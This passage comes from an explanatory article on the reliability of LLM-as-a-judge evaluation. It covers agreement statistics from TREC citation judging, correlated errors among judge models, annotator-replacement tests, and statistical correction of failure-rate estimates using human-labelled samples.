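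Thakur and colleagues then drew about 15 disagreements per topic, 537 pairs in all, and asked an independent person to judge them from scratch. They also had Llama 3.1 405B judge the pairs, using the same prompt they had given GPT-4o.

| Third judge | Condition of the original labels | Kappa with GPT-4o | Kappa with the original assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent person | From scratch | 0.29 | −0.03 |
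| Independent person | GPT-4o's label shown | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | From scratch | 0.60 | −0.20 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4o's label shown | 0.46 | −0.06 |

On the pairs from the first condition, the independent person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the original assessor 31% of the time. This is evidence that many of the disagreements came from errors by the assessors.

The kappas do not measure overall agreement, because the sample contained only pairs on which GPT-4o and the assessor disagreed. A third judge can match at most one of them on each such pair, and the easy pairs, on which they agreed, are missing. The gap between 51% and 31% can still be used to estimate the gap over the full set. Where GPT-4o and the assessor agreed, a third judge must match both or neither, so only the 44% of pairs on which they disagreed can contribute to the gap. If the sampled disagreements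 are typical, the independent person would match GPT-4o about 9 percentage points more often than they would match the assessor over all the pairs judged from scratch.

This result depends on one person, who labelled half of the disputed pairs "full support". The original assessors had labelled 47% of them "no support". A stricter person might have agreed with the assessors more often.

### Rankings can be right when labels are wrong

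Agreement looks much better for whole systems. Thakur and colleagues ranked the submissions by weighted precision and recall, once with the human labels and once with GPT-4o's. They compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of systems in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Tau was above 0.79 in every comparison, so about nine in ten pairs were in the same order.

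This is compatible with 56% agreement on single pairs because random errors partly cancel over hundreds of sentences. A judge that is equally lenient towards every system also leaves the ranking unchanged. With the weights used for precision and recall, labels in the from-scratch condition averaged 0.53 for people and 0.64 for GPT-4o. Someone choosing between systems could tolerate that difference, but it would distort an estimate of how often citations fail.

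The 2025 evaluation at TREC showed the same pattern with a newer judge, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 120B. Assessors and the model graded answers to 17 longer requests on the same three-level scale. The two rankings were again similar overall, but the model gave a higher recall score to every system that people had also graded. The size of the difference varied between systems. One system had a recall of 0.48 and ranked 17th when people graded it, but had a recall of 0.79 and ranked 6th when the model did. A high rank correlation therefore gives a developer little assurance that the model's scores will show whether a particular system has improved.

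### A judge that matches the average

Newer models do not always agree closely with people either. In *Unjamming Deferrals*, Farinas, Garcia and colleagues (2026) built an assistant that uses a set of policy documents to answer students' questions about postponing exams. Three people scored its answers to 43 questions for groundedness (support from the documents) and correctness, each from 0 to 2. GPT-5.4 scored the same answers, given the same rubric, the retrieved text and three scored examples. The table gives weighted kappas.

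| Score | Between people | GPT-5.4 and people | GPT-5.4 and people, second version of the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groundedness | 0.87 | 0.400 | 0.389 |
| Correctness | 0.60 | 0.144 | 0.463 |

The people agreed closely with each other about groundedness, so a vague rubric cannot easily explain the judge's lower agreement. Average scores alone would have hidden this problem, because the people's groundedness scores averaged 1.63 and GPT-5.4's averaged 1.67. They chose the same score for only 28 of the 39 answers scored for groundedness.

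The second version of the assistant ran the same small model at full numerical precision on a hosted service. People scored its correctness at 1.43, up from 1.24 for the first version, but GPT-5.4's scores improved much less. A university that relied on GPT-5.4 alone would have underestimated how much worse the cheaper version was. The kappas are uncertain because there were so few questions, and the two versions also differed in other parts of the software.

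### A judge that answers the wrong question

A judge can apply its instructions well and still produce a misleading result. Rodrigues studied teams of three AI agents planning a trip, where the booking agent's instructions named the wrong destination. A judge checked each output against six facts and flagged anything incompatible with them. When every agent could read the others' outputs, the hallucination rate rose from 0.289 to 0.554, and Rodrigues initially concluded that the error had spread through the team.

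However, the other agents were often just reporting the booking agent's mistake. Three new judges labelled 1,832 outputs, separating wrong values that an agent stated as its own from those it attributed to another source. For wrong values that the agents stated as their own, the difference between the two conditions was −0.021 (95% confidence interval −0.046 to 0.004). When every mention was counted, using the same judges' labels, the difference was 0.200, which is most of the original increase. Among the 50 outputs from teammates who had seen the wrong destination, the majority label for 49 was that the teammate attributed it to someone else, and the remaining output gave the correct destination.

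Rodrigues withdrew the original claim. Later runs were less uniform, and some combinations of judge and prompt showed a small increase in asserted errors. The three judges' agreement on whether a value was asserted (Fleiss' kappa of 0.763) shows that the label is repeatable, but no human labels were available to check whether it is correct.

The same problem can affect justifications that discuss conflicting evidence. Suppose the evidence also includes a leaflet that misprints the year of the bridge's closure, and the model writes, "The leaflet gives 1978, but the inspection records give 1987." A judge that looks for incompatible dates could flag 1978, although the leaflet does contain it. The actual error is that the model invented the inspection records. Rodrigues recommends labeling asserted and attributed errors separately, reporting both rates, and testing the judge on cases known to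 assert wrong values. The remaining advice is to use judges from different vendors and to check a sample against human labels.

### Why agreement between models is weak evidence

Agreement between two judges is stronger evidence that a label is correct when their errors are independent. Suppose each judge is right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no label. With independent errors, both are right 64% of the time and both are wrong 4% of the time, so they agree on 68% of cases, and 94% of those shared labels are right. If they make exactly the same errors, they agree on every case, but only 80% of the shared labels are right.

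Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far real judges share errors. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, which is close to labelling a claim supported, contradicted or unsupported. The main test had 1,000 sentence pairs, each with labels from 100 people, and treated the most common human label as correct. If k is the number of judges and φ̄ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, the number of effectively independent votes is:

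n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ̄)

With nine judges and an average correlation of 0.391, n is 9 / 4.13, or about 2.2. Adding judges with the same correlation could not raise n above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

The majority vote of all nine judges was right on 72.0% of the pairs, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On another set of sentences, the panel scored 77.7% and the best judge 84.2%. In the main test, even when all nine judges agreed on a label, that label was wrong 9.1% of the time. Choosing models from different companies helped little, since the three most correlated pairs of judges each combined models from different families. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

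Some of these "errors" may be defensible readings, because Kohli deliberately included many sentences that people disagree on. But even on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people chose the same label, the nine judges were equivalent to only about 2.7 independent votes.

The TREC follow-up fits this pattern. Llama 3.1 405B agreed with GPT-4o much more closely than the independent person did, and both models labelled about half of the disputed pairs "partial support". Both may have been right, or both may have given too much credit to passages on the right theme. The independent person's agreement is better evidence that GPT-4o was right than Llama's is, because a person is less likely than another model to make the same mistakes as GPT-4o.

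### Replacing people

The best argument for replacing human annotators with models is that people make mistakes too. Kasner and colleagues checked samples of the error annotations and found that 49.5% of the models' and 45.3% of the crowdworkers' were fully correct. The comparison is not exact, because the model sample also included a second task, detecting propaganda, and it does not count errors that either group missed. Still, it shows that a model can disagree with crowdworkers without being worse than they are.

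*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) turns this argument into a statistical rule. The test leaves out one annotator at a time and compares how well that person and the model match the remaining annotators. The model gets a small allowance because it is cheaper. If it beats at least half of the annotators by a statistically significant margin, the test justifies using the model in place of human annotators.

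A newer version, *AltRA-Test* (2026), works when different people have labelled different items. It tests whether agreement in a group of people and a model is no worse, within a margin, than agreement among people alone. About 100 annotated items are often enough.

Both tests compare the model with the available human annotators. If those annotators agree only slightly better than chance, as they did on severity in the PTSD study, passing is weak evidence that the model annotates well. *AltRA-Test* therefore recommends reporting human agreement alongside the test result, and acknowledges that the test cannot detect errors that the annotators and the model share.

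### Using a model as a first pass

A model can also sort the material so that people spend their time on the doubtful cases. In the TREC data, assessors who reviewed only the pairs that GPT-4o labelled "no support" would have seen about 40% of the pairs that people labelled "no support". Reviewing the model's "partial support" pairs as well would have raised this to 83%, and the assessors would have read only 54% of the material.

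The other 17%, about 400 pairs, were among those GPT-4o labelled fully supported, so people should also review a random sample of the pairs the judge gives that label, without seeing its labels. If reviewers need help navigating long evidence, showing them the judge's quotations is probably safer than showing its verdicts, although a well-chosen quotation can also influence them.

### Keeping a human-labelled sample

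Researchers can also use human labels to correct the failure rate estimated from the judge's labels. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the correction from the previous section to model judges and gives confidence intervals that reflect uncertainty in both the judged material and the human-labelled sample.

The second source of uncertainty can be the larger one. Suppose a judge has the same error rates as the annotators in the earlier example, where the correction turned 17% into 10%. If its false-alarm rate was estimated from 5 errors on 50 sound justifications, the true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 21%, so the corrected rate could be anywhere from zero to 17%. With 50 errors on 500 sound justifications, the range for the corrected rate would narrow to about 6% to 13%. Both ranges leave out the uncertainty in the judge's 80% detection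 rate.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that corrected estimates can become unstable when the human-labelled sample is small. It also warns against using one sample to correct results for several models. A project should collect new labels when the judge, the prompt or the kind of evidence changes.
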